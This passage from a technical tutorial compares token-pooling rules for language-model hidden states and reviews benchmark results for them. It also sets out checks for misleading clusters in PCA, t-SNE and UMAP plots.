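Here $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the average vectors of the two groups, and $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance within the groups. Its inverse gives the most weight to directions with little variation inside each group, and PCA may rank these directions last.

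Suppose complaints and thank-you notes differ by 2 units on one coordinate, with a standard deviation of 0.5 within each group. On 50 other coordinates, all messages vary with a standard deviation of 5 for unrelated reasons. With enough training messages, a classifier reaches an AUROC of 0.998. The useful coordinate has a variance of only 1.25, against 25 for each of the others, so it would be about the 51st PCA axis. t-SNE and UMAP would also fail to separate the groups, because they rely on distances between messages. The average squared distance is 2,500.5 between two complaints and 2,504.5 between a complaint and a thank-you note, while individual pairs differ from these averages by about 500.

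An AUROC can also say how far apart the groups lie along the classifier's own direction. If both groups have a normal distribution with the same spread and their averages are $\delta$ standard deviations apart, then

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi(\delta/\sqrt{2}),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.76 corresponds to a separation of 1.0 and an AUROC of 0.78 to 1.1, so the two would look almost the same even in a plot along the ideal direction. At 0.98 the separation is 2.9, enough for two visible clumps.

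### PoolBench's ranking of 19 rules

PoolBench is the broadest comparison for causal models. Agarwal took 37,693 passages from 20 public data sets, covering concepts from styles such as academic tone to grammatical features such as negation. Most passages have 300 to 500 tokens, but those for toxicity and deference are much shorter. Nearly every concept has about 700 positive and 700 negative training passages. The concept direction is the difference between the average vectors of the two groups, and each score is an AUROC on passages outside the classifier's training set.

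| Rule | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of four segment means | 0.7802 | 0.7836 | 0.7758 | 0.7799 |
| Attention-weighted mean | 0.7747 | 0.7650 | 0.7710 | 0.7702 |
| Mean | 0.7673 | 0.7751 | 0.7676 | 0.7700 |
| Mean of content words | 0.7661 | 0.7731 | 0.7660 | 0.7684 |
| Mean of the last 16 tokens | 0.7688 | 0.7752 | 0.7538 | 0.7659 |
| Last token | 0.7768 | 0.7642 | 0.7509 | 0.7640 |
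| Mean of the last 4 tokens | 0.7685 | 0.7690 | 0.7417 | 0.7597 |
| Maximum | 0.7506 | 0.7527 | 0.7393 | 0.7475 |
| Mean of named entities | 0.7430 | 0.7395 | 0.7307 | 0.7377 |
| Frequency-weighted mean | 0.5921 | 0.6118 | 0.6132 | 0.6057 |
| First token | 0.5003 | 0.4981 | 0.5071 | 0.5018 |

The first token scores no better than guessing because it is always the same BOS token. Most of the other rules score very close to one another. The four-segment mean beats the last token by 0.016, and Agarwal treats average differences above roughly 0.015 as reliable. The plain mean beats the last token by 0.006, well below that threshold, and in Llama the last token beats the plain mean. Agarwal also used the layer where the plain mean scored best in each model, which slightly favors averaging.

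The winner's lead of 0.010 in average score over the plain mean is hard to explain, because the two rules produce very similar vectors. For passages of 300 to 500 tokens, the four segments differ in length by at most three tokens, so a token in the shortest segment gets only about 4% more weight than the others. A rule that supposedly uses one random token per passage matches the mean to within 0.002 for sentiment and frustration in Llama, although a single token should be far noisier. A rule named after CLS has the same formula as the first-token rule but averages 0.6633. The code may therefore differ from the definitions, for example by averaging a random sample of tokens, or by using the first real word instead of the BOS token.

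The choice of direction matters more than the choice among the leading rules. Averaged over all rules and concepts, the difference between group averages scores 0.7373, while a direction from PCA on the contrast between the groups scores 0.7057. This gap of 0.0316 is twice the one between the four-segment mean and the last token. An ordinary PCA plot doesn't use the labels, so its directions could easily score even lower.

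### Large differences between concepts

The averages hide much larger differences between concepts. These are some of the scores for Llama:

| Concept | Last token | Mean | Four-segment mean | Maximum | Frequency-weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic tone | 0.997 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.884 | 0.515 |
| Narrative | 0.987 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.954 | 0.579 |
| Numerical precision | 0.963 | 0.977 | 0.975 | 0.993 | 0.742 |
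| Film-review sentiment | 0.934 | 0.878 | 0.898 | 0.839 | 0.851 |
| Toxicity | 0.834 | 0.905 | 0.909 | 0.775 | 0.904 |
| Frustration | 0.870 | 0.874 | 0.877 | 0.809 | 0.828 |
| Conditional statements | 0.693 | 0.416 | 0.492 | 0.465 | 0.401 |
| Causation | 0.418 | 0.408 | 0.433 | 0.447 | 0.411 |

In Agarwal's detailed scores for Llama, the four-segment mean beats the last token by 0.075 for toxicity and 0.007 for frustration, but the last token beats the mean by 0.037 for sentiment and 0.200 for conditional statements. These scores contradict Agarwal's claim that, on concepts of medium difficulty, the mean wins by 0.042 to 0.113 for every concept and model.

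The frequency-weighted rule in the last column gives rare words more weight and then removes the first principal component from the pooled vectors. It fails badly on academic tone and narrative, which other rules separate almost perfectly, but does as well as the plain mean on toxicity. This is probably because the positive and negative passages for the easy concepts come from different sources, such as scientific abstracts and Reddit posts. The difference between sources would then be the largest variation in the data, and the rule removes it. A PCA plot should therefore show these concepts clearly on its first axis. For toxicity and sentiment, removing the first component barely reduces performance, so the first axis of a plot probably shows something else, even though classifiers do well.

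A classifier without any information should score about 0.5. Causation, hedging, contrast and legal formality average between 0.39 and 0.41 over all rules and models, which is too far below 0.5 to be the result of guessing. Agarwal still calls these scores near chance and concludes that the models don't represent these concepts well at the chosen layers.

Another possible explanation is how Agarwal built the passages. For these concepts, each negative passage is a copy of a positive one, rewritten without words such as "because" or "perhaps". If cross-validation puts one passage of a pair in the training set and the other in the test set, the classifier has learned the opposite label for almost the same vector. When the real signal is weak, this pushes the score below 0.5. A t-SNE plot of such data would probably show many pairs of neighbouring dots, one of each colour. Keeping both passages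 of a pair in the same fold would show whether the concepts are really missing from the vectors.

The scores below 0.5 also distort the ranking by concept. The constant first token has a better average rank than the last token (13.00 against 13.12) because its steady score of 0.50 is higher than most rules' scores on the hardest concepts.

For conditional statements in Llama, the score falls as the mean includes more earlier tokens, from 0.748 for the last 4 tokens to 0.693 for the last 8 and 0.592 for the last 16. This is also odd, because an "if" can occur anywhere in a passage. Rewriting the passages or cutting them to length may have left the two versions with different endings. A last-token plot could then separate them neatly for a reason unrelated to conditions.

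### Where averaging brings little or no gain

Sadeghi and Becker compared the last token with the mean over tokens in newer models and found that neither was clearly better for sentiment. They used the first 120 words of Yelp reviews for sentiment, and true and false answers to TruthfulQA questions for truthfulness. They left special tokens out of the averages and chose a new direction for the averaged vectors.

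| Concept | Model | Last token | Mean | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.983 | 0.989 | +0.006 |
| Sentiment | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.968 | 0.983 | +0.015 |
| Sentiment | Gemma-3-12B | 0.982 | 0.991 | +0.009 |
| Truthfulness | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.957 | 0.941 | −0.016 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.957 | 0.950 | −0.007 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma-3-12B | 0.969 | 0.956 | −0.013 |

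After correction for the number of tests, none of the gains for sentiment are significant, but the losses for truthfulness in LLaMA and Gemma are. Sadeghi and Becker suggest that averaging doesn't hurt for sentiment because it is expressed throughout a review. But an answer may become true or false only at its last word, so the earlier tokens in the mean can't reflect whether it is true.

They also tried projecting every token onto the direction fitted at the last token and keeping the largest value. This lowered the AUROC by 0.04 to 0.10 in all six cases. A direction that works at the last token may not work as well at other positions, so anyone who plots the largest projection should fit the direction on tokens from all positions.

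Ordinary max pooling did better on single sentences in *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*. Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026) used 2,000 sentences from company reports and news for each of three topics, and classifiers that combined nearly all layers of a causal model. Max pooling gave the highest accuracy for social content (92.2%) and governance (86.4%), but the last token gave the highest accuracy for environmental content (95.1%).

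These wins are weak evidence for max pooling because each is the best of 12 combinations of model and rule. For governance in Llama, the rule that did best on validation data was evidently not the maximum. It reached 86.0%, and the maximum reached 86.4%, with a margin of error of about 1.6 points. The classifiers also used almost every layer at once, so their accuracy doesn't describe any single-layer plot. Still, a few words often reveal a sentence's topic (a classifier that used only counts of words and word pairs reached 85.6% for governance), and in a short sentence a maximum can preserve the effect of one such word.

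### BERT and causal models on the same tasks

In *Pool Me Wisely*, Ennadir, Smirnov and colleagues (2025) found much larger gaps when they applied the same rules to BERT and several causal models, with a trained output layer for each task. The table gives accuracy in percent for classification, rank correlation with human ratings times 100 for similarity, and how often the right token was among the top ten for next-token prediction. "Single token" means the last token for the causal models and presumably CLS for BERT.

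| Task | Rule | BERT | GPT-2 | Qwen 2.5 | Mistral-7B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking queries | Single token | 77.2 | 45.5 | 23.2 | 74.8 | 45.1 |
| Banking queries | Mean | 85.1 | 86.5 | 83.5 | 88.2 | 87.6 |
| Banking queries | Maximum | 80.8 | 83.0 | 74.0 | 74.9 | 75.3 |
| Tweets | Single token | 67.6 | 63.9 | 51.7 | 56.7 | 60.4 |
| Tweets | Mean | 69.3 | 68.6 | 69.0 | 67.2 | 67.3 |
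| Tweets | Maximum | 67.1 | 61.3 | 63.0 | 64.9 | 64.8 |
| Sentence similarity | Single token | 58.7 | 60.2 | 28.6 | 51.4 | 1.7 |
| Sentence similarity | Mean | 71.3 | 67.1 | 62.0 | 63.5 | 62.4 |
| Sentence similarity | Maximum | 69.5 | 65.3 | 56.0 | 44.9 | 48.7 |
| Next token | Single token | – | 84.6 | 86.6 | 89.9 | 90.6 |
| Next token | Mean | – | 38.8 | 40.7 | 61.0 | 56.0 |
| Next token | Maximum | – | 36.0 | 37.2 | 9.9 | 32.2 |

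On the banking queries, the mean beats the single token by 8 points in BERT and by 13 to 60 points in the causal models. For predicting the next token, the single token beats the mean. This would be expected if last-token vectors mainly describe the coming word. Wang, Isola and Cheung's captions also clustered better by mean than by last token.

Llama's last-token vectors must hold some information about the sentence, despite its similarity score of 1.7. Sadeghi and Becker's classifiers predicted sentiment almost perfectly from such vectors, though in a slightly newer Llama and at an earlier layer. The information may lie in directions with little variation, which an output layer with fixed training settings learns slowly. Such directions are also hard to see in a plot, so these results could be a better guide to plots than scores from a classifier fitted to find any useful direction.

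Ennadir and colleagues also let the models learn a weight for each token position. In Mistral, the weights became nearly uniform for text classification and concentrated on the final token for next-token prediction. These results support the choice of rule better than the accuracy table alone, because training could have produced any weighting.

Their theory is less useful for plots. It limits how far a small change in the input can move the pooled vector. For a text of $n$ tokens and vectors of $d$ coordinates, the limit contains a factor of $1/\sqrt{n}$ for the mean, 1 for a single token and $\sqrt{\min(n,d)}$ for the maximum. With 100 tokens, the mean's factor is a tenth of the single token's, which suggests a more stable dot. All three limits also contain a term that grows with $n$, so the mean's limit doesn't shrink as texts get longer. Greater stability also doesn't imply better separation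 between dots. If a rule shrinks all distances tenfold, the plotting program rescales the axes and the picture stays the same.

### Crossing the pooling rule with the attention mask

These comparisons change the model along with the mask, since BERT and Llama differ in size, training data and much else. Rastogi used the same model throughout, fine-tuning Qwen3-0.6B to answer multiple-choice questions about a text by comparing the question's vector with each option's vector. Each vector came from either the last token or the mean of its span, and the attention was either causal or bidirectional. The table gives accuracy on new examples from the training sources and on five sources not used in training.

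| Question / option vector | Training sources, causal | Training sources, bidirectional | New sources, causal | New sources, bidirectional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last / last | 82.0% | 77.1% | 78.0% | 66.2% |
| Mean / last | 81.7% | 77.2% | 76.7% | 71.3% |
| Mean / mean | 81.8% | 78.3% | 76.8% | 70.7% |
| Last / mean | 81.8% | 75.8% | 76.2% | 64.4% |

With causal attention, the four combinations are almost equal on the training sources. Averaging is easier with this prompt than it would be for whole texts, because the text comes before the questions. Every question or option token can draw on the entire text, so the mean includes no tokens computed from only its beginning. With bidirectional attention, averaging the question tokens raises accuracy on new sources by 5 to 6 points. This makes sense because the last token has no special access to the text in that setting.

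Removing the mask lowered accuracy under every rule, by up to 12 points on new sources. Qwen3 was pretrained with a causal mask, and the fine-tuning changed only small added matrices for two passes through the data. Longer training might have closed the gap. Switching off the mask to plot hidden states from an ordinary Llama or Qwen would be worse still, because those models were never trained to run without it.

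### Length, spread and training

Averaging dilutes a signal that only a few tokens carry and makes a signal spread across the whole text clearer, and both effects grow with length. This fits several of the results. Academic tone is present throughout a passage, so nearly any average of its tokens works. Digits occur in only some tokens, and max pooling does best on numerical precision even in long passages. The same pattern appears in a vision transformer that Ennadir and colleagues tested. CLS did better than the mean at distinguishing bird species (77.5% against 71.5%), which often depends on small details, while the mean did better at classifying scenes (56.9% against 54.5%).

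Toxicity is an exception, because the maximum scores lowest of the rules in the concept table even though a few offensive words often decide the label. The toxicity texts are short, and if they also vary a lot in length, the maximum's dependence on length may cancel its advantage in picking out those words.

The two results for sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B also differ. The last token scores 0.056 higher than the mean on Agarwal's film reviews, but 0.006 lower on Sadeghi and Becker's Yelp reviews. Most of a long film review may describe the plot, with the verdict near the end, which would favour the last token. But Agarwal also used a much later layer, a different kind of direction and averages that included the BOS token, so the type of review is only one possible cause.

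Training a model with a pooling rule can reduce these differences. Rastogi trained each combination with its own rule and got nearly equal results under the causal mask. Similarly, the gap between CLS and the mean closed once Reimers and Gurevych trained BERT with CLS pooling. The large gaps that Ennadir and colleagues found come from models whose original training never required the last token to summarise a text.

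### Models trained to produce one vector per text

For an embedding model, the best starting point is the pooling rule it was trained with. According to Rastogi, Qwen3 Embedding keeps the causal mask and uses the last token's vector to represent the text. LLM2Vec uses the mean of the token vectors. NV-Embed combines the token vectors through an extra learned layer, so neither the last token nor a plain mean reproduces its output.

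Averaging the tokens of Qwen3 Embedding would mix in vectors that its training shaped only indirectly. Taking the last token from LLM2Vec would use a single position from a model adapted for averaging. The input format should also match the one used in training, including any marker at the end of the text. Hazenoot and colleagues followed the recommended format for Qwen3-Embedding-8B and put an instruction about the topic before each sentence. Changing that instruction could move every point in a plot, so all texts need the same one.

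An embedding model doesn't always make a concept easier to classify. With a simple classifier, Qwen3-Embedding-8B reached 94.3% for environmental content, 92.5% for social content and 83.6% for governance, while the best classifiers on ordinary causal models reached 95.1%, 92.2% and 86.4%. In a plot, its advantage is more likely to be in the distances between texts. Qwen3 Embedding's training uses cosine similarity, so related texts should be close by that measure. Cosine distance is therefore the natural choice for t-SNE and UMAP plots, and for PCA it makes sense to scale each vector to length one.

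## Testing whether a cluster comes from the token choice

When complaints and thank-you notes form two clusters, the cause may be what the messages say, or it may be their length, their endings or where they came from. A few more plots of the same vectors can usually separate these explanations:

1. Save the hidden state of every token at the chosen layer, with its text, position, source and label. For 4,000 tokens this takes about 33 MB at 16-bit precision. Every later plot then uses the same model run, so a changed prompt format can't explain a difference between plots.
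2. Remove or shrink any first-token outlier, then make last-token, mean-pooled and per-token plots of the same texts. A cluster that appears only in the last-token plot may come from punctuation, and one that appears only in the mean-pooled plot may come from length. It may also be real, since Zhao and colleagues found that the same prompts group by harmfulness at one token and by refusal at a later one.
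3. Colour the dots by text length, final token and source, and the per-token plot also by position. Do this before colouring by label, because it is tempting to stop looking once the label fits the clusters.
4. Repeat the plots with texts matched on any feature that lines up with the clusters.
5. Measure how well the labels separate, both in the full space and in the plot, and compare the results with shuffled labels.
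6. Run t-SNE or UMAP again with other settings and slightly altered data.

### Matching texts by length

Length deserves the most suspicion in a mean-pooled plot. Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, derive the expected cosine similarity between the means of two unrelated texts with $m$ and $n$ tokens:

$$\mathbb{E}[\cos] \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{(1 + \rho/m)(1 + \rho/n)}}.$$

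Here $\rho$ is the total variance of the token vectors divided by the squared length of their shared average. In a simulation with random vectors, Mitra and Kumar used values that give $\rho \approx 41$. Two 12-token messages would then have a similarity of 0.23, and two 31-token messages 0.43. Tokens in real text are correlated, so the numbers will differ, but long texts can still cluster because of their length alone.

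The size of the effect depends on the model. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) cut the same 20,000 Reddit comments to different lengths and measured their average similarity. From 10 to 150 words, the average rose from 0.904 to 0.968 in DeBERTa, a BERT-style model, and from 0.452 to 0.612 in BGE, an embedding model. In mpnet, another embedding model, it stayed between 0.125 and 0.151 with no steady trend. The test doesn't completely isolate length, because cutting a text also reduces the variety of its content, and Gao and colleagues found that variety matters more than length.

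An earlier DeBERTa analysis had suggested that comments by conservative users, but not those by liberal users, became more alike after late 2022. Liu and Shu replaced each comment with a random one of about the same length, drawn from all groups and months. This placebo reproduced 81% of the difference between the two groups. They ran a second test because short comments from different years may also differ in content. It cut a single pool of comments to the observed lengths and reproduced 78% of the difference.

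For the shop messages, matching is simpler. In the earlier example, 80 complaints and 20 thank-you notes end in a question mark, and the numbers are reversed for full stops. Keeping 20 messages for each combination of kind and ending leaves 80 of the 200. If complaints and thanks still separate, the final punctuation mark can't be the reason.

A placebo plot avoids discarding 120 messages. It keeps each message's original colour but replaces its vector with that of a random message with the same ending and a similar length. The replacement should be equally likely to be a complaint or a thank-you note. Otherwise most replacements for complaints would be complaints, and some of the real difference would remain. Any separation left in the placebo plot is due to length and punctuation.

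### Scores against shuffled labels

The silhouette score uses average distances, so it can be low for groups with irregular shapes. Nearest-neighbour agreement is a useful alternative. *MAPLE* (2026), which introduces a projection method, calls it neighbourhood hit and defines it as the share of a point's $k$ nearest neighbours that have the same label. With 100 complaints and 100 thanks, shuffling the labels gives a baseline score of about 0.50. The baseline is higher when the groups are unequal, and would be about 0.82 if 90% of the messages were complaints.

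The baseline for either score comes from shuffling the labels 999 times and recomputing the score each time. This takes little compute because the vectors and the plot stay the same. In a per-token plot, each shuffle must give all tokens from the same text the same label, because they are not independent observations.

Scoring better than shuffled labels shows only that the real labels are related to the vectors. Clusters caused by punctuation would easily pass this test if complaints and thanks had different endings. A stricter test shuffles labels only among messages with the same ending and similar length. This keeps all 200 messages and checks whether the labels are related to the vectors beyond what ending and length explain.

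If the plot scores much higher than the full space, the projection has probably exaggerated the separation. A projection can also hide clusters that exist in the full space. Bergam and colleagues sampled points from two high-dimensional clusters, and t-SNE displayed both clearly. When they added one point at the average of the whole data set, the clusters disappeared from the plot. A t-SNE plot without visible clusters is therefore weak evidence against a good score in the full space.

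If both scores are low, the plot may be accurate, because labels don't always correspond to clusters in the original space. A classifier may still find the label information in that space.

### Repeating the projection

A cluster can appear in every UMAP plot and still be false, so the common check of rerunning UMAP with different random seeds isn't enough. In *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026) ran UMAP 1,000 times on one sample from a single three-dimensional normal distribution, which has no clusters. The plots were almost identical, and all showed the same false patches of high and low density because UMAP was reproducing accidents of that sample.

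Adding a little random noise to the data before each run, or leaving out some of the points, tests whether a cluster is a false pattern. Across 31 data sets, noise of 1% or 5% reduced false patterns without much effect on the usual quality measures, but larger amounts damaged the local neighbourhoods. With hidden states, it makes sense to leave out whole texts, because if only some of a text's tokens were removed, the rest would still form a cluster.

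UMAP's number of neighbours also matters, because a low value can produce misleading clusters. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang and colleagues varied it from 15 to the equivalent of 8,000 and kept only the patterns that appeared in every plot. This test could reject small clusters that are real, but a pattern that passes is unlikely to depend on the setting. Their points weren't hidden states, but the same check works for hidden states.

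### Centring, scaling and distance

The processing steps in Ning and colleagues' pipeline can change a plot as much as the token rule does, and some of them interact with pooling. For example, they use uncentred PCA, and pooling makes the average vector shared by all texts more prominent. If that vector has length 10 and the tokens vary around it with a total variance of 100, the shared direction holds about half the total squared length. Averaging 25 independent tokens per text reduces the variance to 4 and raises the share to 96%. Centred PCA is therefore the better default for comparing texts.

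Scaling vectors to length one after centring is risky because it can reverse which of two groups is tighter. Suppose two complaints lie very close to the overall average, at (0.1, 0) and (−0.1, 0) after centring, and two thank-you notes lie at (3, 0) and (3, 1). Before scaling, the complaints are 0.2 apart and the thank-you notes are 1 apart. After scaling, the complaints are 2 apart and the thank-you notes are about 0.32 apart.

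Liu and Shu saw this with real texts. In a published experiment, writers given an idea by an AI produced stories that were more alike than those of writers without help. The effect was 0.58 to 1.03 standard deviations with the original vectors, but −0.23 to −0.39 after centring and scaling. The AI-assisted stories lay closer to the overall average, so scaling stretched them the most.

Centring followed by cosine distance does the same thing in t-SNE and UMAP, because cosine distance ignores length. It is still a reasonable way to remove a direction that all texts share, but a second plot with Euclidean distances, which centring alone doesn't change, is a useful check.

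Ning and colleagues' most novel result holds under several of these choices. They found that the outputs attention blocks and feed-forward blocks add to the hidden states occupied separate regions in PCA plots of averages, with and without scaling, and in a UMAP plot of individual vectors with cosine distance. A separation between complaints and thanks would be more convincing if it also held under several choices.

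### Axes fitted on tokens or on pooled vectors

The same points can look different if PCA gets its axes from different data. The following example has four messages with two tokens each. Each token is a point in two dimensions, and the plot can show only one axis.

| Message | Tokens | Mean | Mean on the token axis | Mean on the pooled axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint 1 | (−6, 2), (4, 2) | (−1, 2) | −1 | 2 |
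| Complaint 2 | (−4, 2), (6, 2) | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 |
| Thanks 1 | (−6, −2), (4, −2) | (−1, −2) | −1 | −2 |
| Thanks 2 | (−4, −2), (6, −2) | (1, −2) | 1 | −2 |

The eight tokens have a variance of 26 horizontally and 4 vertically, so PCA on the tokens picks the horizontal axis. When the four means are plotted on that axis, each complaint falls exactly on top of a thank-you note. The means have a variance of 1 horizontally and 4 vertically, so PCA on the means picks the vertical axis. Plotting the same four means on that axis completely separates the complaints from the thank-you notes.

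For texts of equal length, the covariance matrices add up:

$$\Sigma_{\text{tokens}} = \Sigma_{\text{means}} + \Sigma_{\text{within}},$$

where $\Sigma_{\text{within}}$ is the average covariance of the tokens inside a text. In the example, the horizontal variance of 26 is 1 between messages plus 25 within them. PCA on tokens therefore tends to follow differences between words and positions, while PCA on means ignores them.

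Ning and colleagues average the vectors before fitting PCA for their position curves. For their plots of layers and of block outputs, they fit PCA to all the vectors and then project averages onto those axes.

When comparing the last-token and mean-pooled plots, it helps to make each one twice, once with its own axes and once with axes fitted on all tokens. If the plots differ only when each has its own axes, the axes probably cause the difference.

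Fitting axes on group averages and then plotting the individual points can also make arbitrary groups look different, a problem well known to researchers who study anatomical shape. *Thirty years of geometric morphometrics* gives an example with 100 males and 100 females, in which the females form two arbitrary groups of 50. The two female groups overlap completely in an ordinary PCA plot but separate slightly when the axes are fitted on the group averages. *An Exploration of Pathologies of Multilevel Principal Components Analysis* finds that such false differences shrink as the groups get larger.

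Hidden states have so many coordinates that an axis chosen using the labels can make groups look far apart even when they don't differ. For example, if half of 200 vectors of pure noise with 4,096 independent coordinates are labeled "complaint" at random, the two groups lie about 9 standard deviations apart along the line that joins their averages. The effect is smaller in real hidden states because they vary in fewer independent directions. Plotting only messages that weren't used to choose the axis removes the effect. Ordinary PCA on the 200 pooled vectors avoids this particular error because it doesn't use the labels.

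### Good neighbourhoods and mixed labels in BERT

A plot can represent the vectors well without grouping them by label. In *Do BERT Embeddings Encode Narrative Dimensions?*, Bei, Chun and colleagues (2026) labelled 5,088 words and short phrases from the first five chapters of *Pride and Prejudice* as character, time, space, causality or other. They used UMAP to plot the final-layer BERT vectors of the 1,518 items in the first four categories.

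The plot has a trustworthiness of 0.948. This measure checks whether points that are neighbours in the plot are also neighbours in the full space. The formula in *Trustworthy Dimensionality Reduction* (2024) penalises false neighbours, which are among the $k$ nearest to a point in the plot but not in the full space. A false neighbour that is really the $r$-th nearest adds $r - k$ to a total penalty $E$. For $n$ points, the score is

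$$T = 1 - \frac{E}{E_{\max}}, \qquad E_{\max} = \frac{nk(2n - 3k - 1)}{2},$$

where $E_{\max}$ is the largest penalty possible when $k$ is small compared with $n$. A perfect plot scores 1 and a random arrangement about 0.5. For 1,518 points and a small $k$, a score of 0.948 means that the neighbours shown in the plot are on average almost 80 places too far down the true ranking. The plot is good, but it isn't as close to perfect as the number suggests.

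Bei and colleagues also ran k-means with 12 clusters on the full 768-coordinate vectors and compared the clusters with the labels. The adjusted Rand index was 0.081. The Rand index (RI) is the share of all pairs of points on which two groupings agree, by putting the pair together in both or apart in both. The adjusted version corrects for chance:

$$\text{ARI} = \frac{\text{RI} - \mathbb{E}[\text{RI}]}{1 - \mathbb{E}[\text{RI}]}.$$

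This index is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for unrelated ones. It compares clusters in the full space with the labels, so it doesn't conflict with trustworthiness, which compares the plot with the full space.

The index could be low even if no cluster mixed two labels, so the 0.081 that Bei and colleagues read as near-random agreement is weak evidence of mixing. Character items make up 77.5% of the plotted points. If k-means had split them evenly into nine pure clusters and given each of the other labels its own cluster, the index would still be only 0.11, because it penalises every pair of character items in different clusters. The clusters' composition is better evidence of mixing, since character items dominated 11 of the 12 clusters and neither space nor causality had a cluster of its own. Neighbourhood hit would be more informative than the index if it were computed for each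 label and compared with its chance level. For space items that level is only 9%, the share of a space item's neighbours that would also be space items if the labels were shuffled.

A linear classifier using BERT's vectors reached 94% accuracy on all five categories. Always answering "other" would give 70%, and a control with random vectors in place of BERT's scored 47%. These results show that BERT's vectors contain information about the labels, but not that the information is about narrative. About 60% of character items are pronouns and 19% are proper nouns, so much of the classifier's accuracy may come from word type.

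Character items spread towards the edge of the plot, and the others gathered near the centre. Averaging may explain part of this pattern. Bei and colleagues averaged the vectors of items with several word fragments, which tends to pull a point towards the overall mean. About 30% of space and time items have more than one word, compared with 4% of character items. Plotting only single-word items would show how much of the pattern comes from averaging, and colouring by part of speech would show how much comes from grammar.

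### The same word vectors under PCA and Aligned UMAP

A test of the projection itself has to keep the points the same. *LayerFlow* (Sevastjanova, Gerling and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that does this for BERT. The tool plots one word in many sentences at every layer, using PCA and Aligned UMAP, a version of UMAP that keeps the layouts of successive layers comparable. It can also draw a line from each dot to its nearest neighbour in the full space. Long lines between clusters are a sign that the plot has separated true neighbours.

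A computational linguist used the tool to examine three words, and neither method was always better:

| Word | PCA | Aligned UMAP |
|---|---|---|
| "strike" | many nearest neighbours in different clusters | three clusters that mostly match the full space |
| "cell" | phones apart on the first axis, biology and prisons apart on the second in some layers | phones apart, other senses close together but still distinct |
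| "post" | not examined | distinct clusters that the full space doesn't support |

Aligned UMAP had a lower quality score for "cell", but the linguist traced this to the clustering algorithm, which had merged three visibly separate senses. PCA also separated "cell" in the phrase "cell block" from other mentions of prison cells, so a cluster can reflect a neighbouring word as well as a sense.

The "post" plots are the most worrying because Aligned UMAP drew separate clusters in the early layers, where nearly all the vectors were so similar that clustering in the full space put them into one group with a few outliers. Many dots also lay in a different cluster from their nearest neighbour. A cluster that appears under only one projection therefore needs a check in the full space. These observations come from one expert and at most about 150 dots per layer, so they don't show how often each method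 fails.

### What a caption should state

Readers can't repeat any of these checks if they don't know what the dots are. Mitra and Kumar recommend reporting token counts beside any similarity result, and the same applies to plots. A caption for the shop messages might read as follows, with invented numbers:

> Each dot is the mean hidden state of one message's tokens at layer 14 of Llama-3.1-8B, excluding the BOS token. The input was raw text without a chat template. The 200 messages (100 complaints and 100 thanks) contain 4,000 tokens in total, with a median length of 23 tokens for complaints and 16 for thanks. The plot uses centred PCA, fitted to the 200 plotted means without scaling, and its two axes hold 14% and 6% of the variance. The silhouette score by label in the full space is 0.12, compared with a highest score of 0.01 across 999 shuffles of the labels.

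The caption of a last-token plot should name the token if all texts share it, or list the most common final tokens if they don't. For a chat prompt, it should also state whether that token ends the user's message or the template. The caption of a per-token plot should also include the number of dots and any token filter. For t-SNE and UMAP plots, the caption should give the distance measure and the perplexity (t-SNE) or number of neighbours (UMAP) instead of the variance figures.
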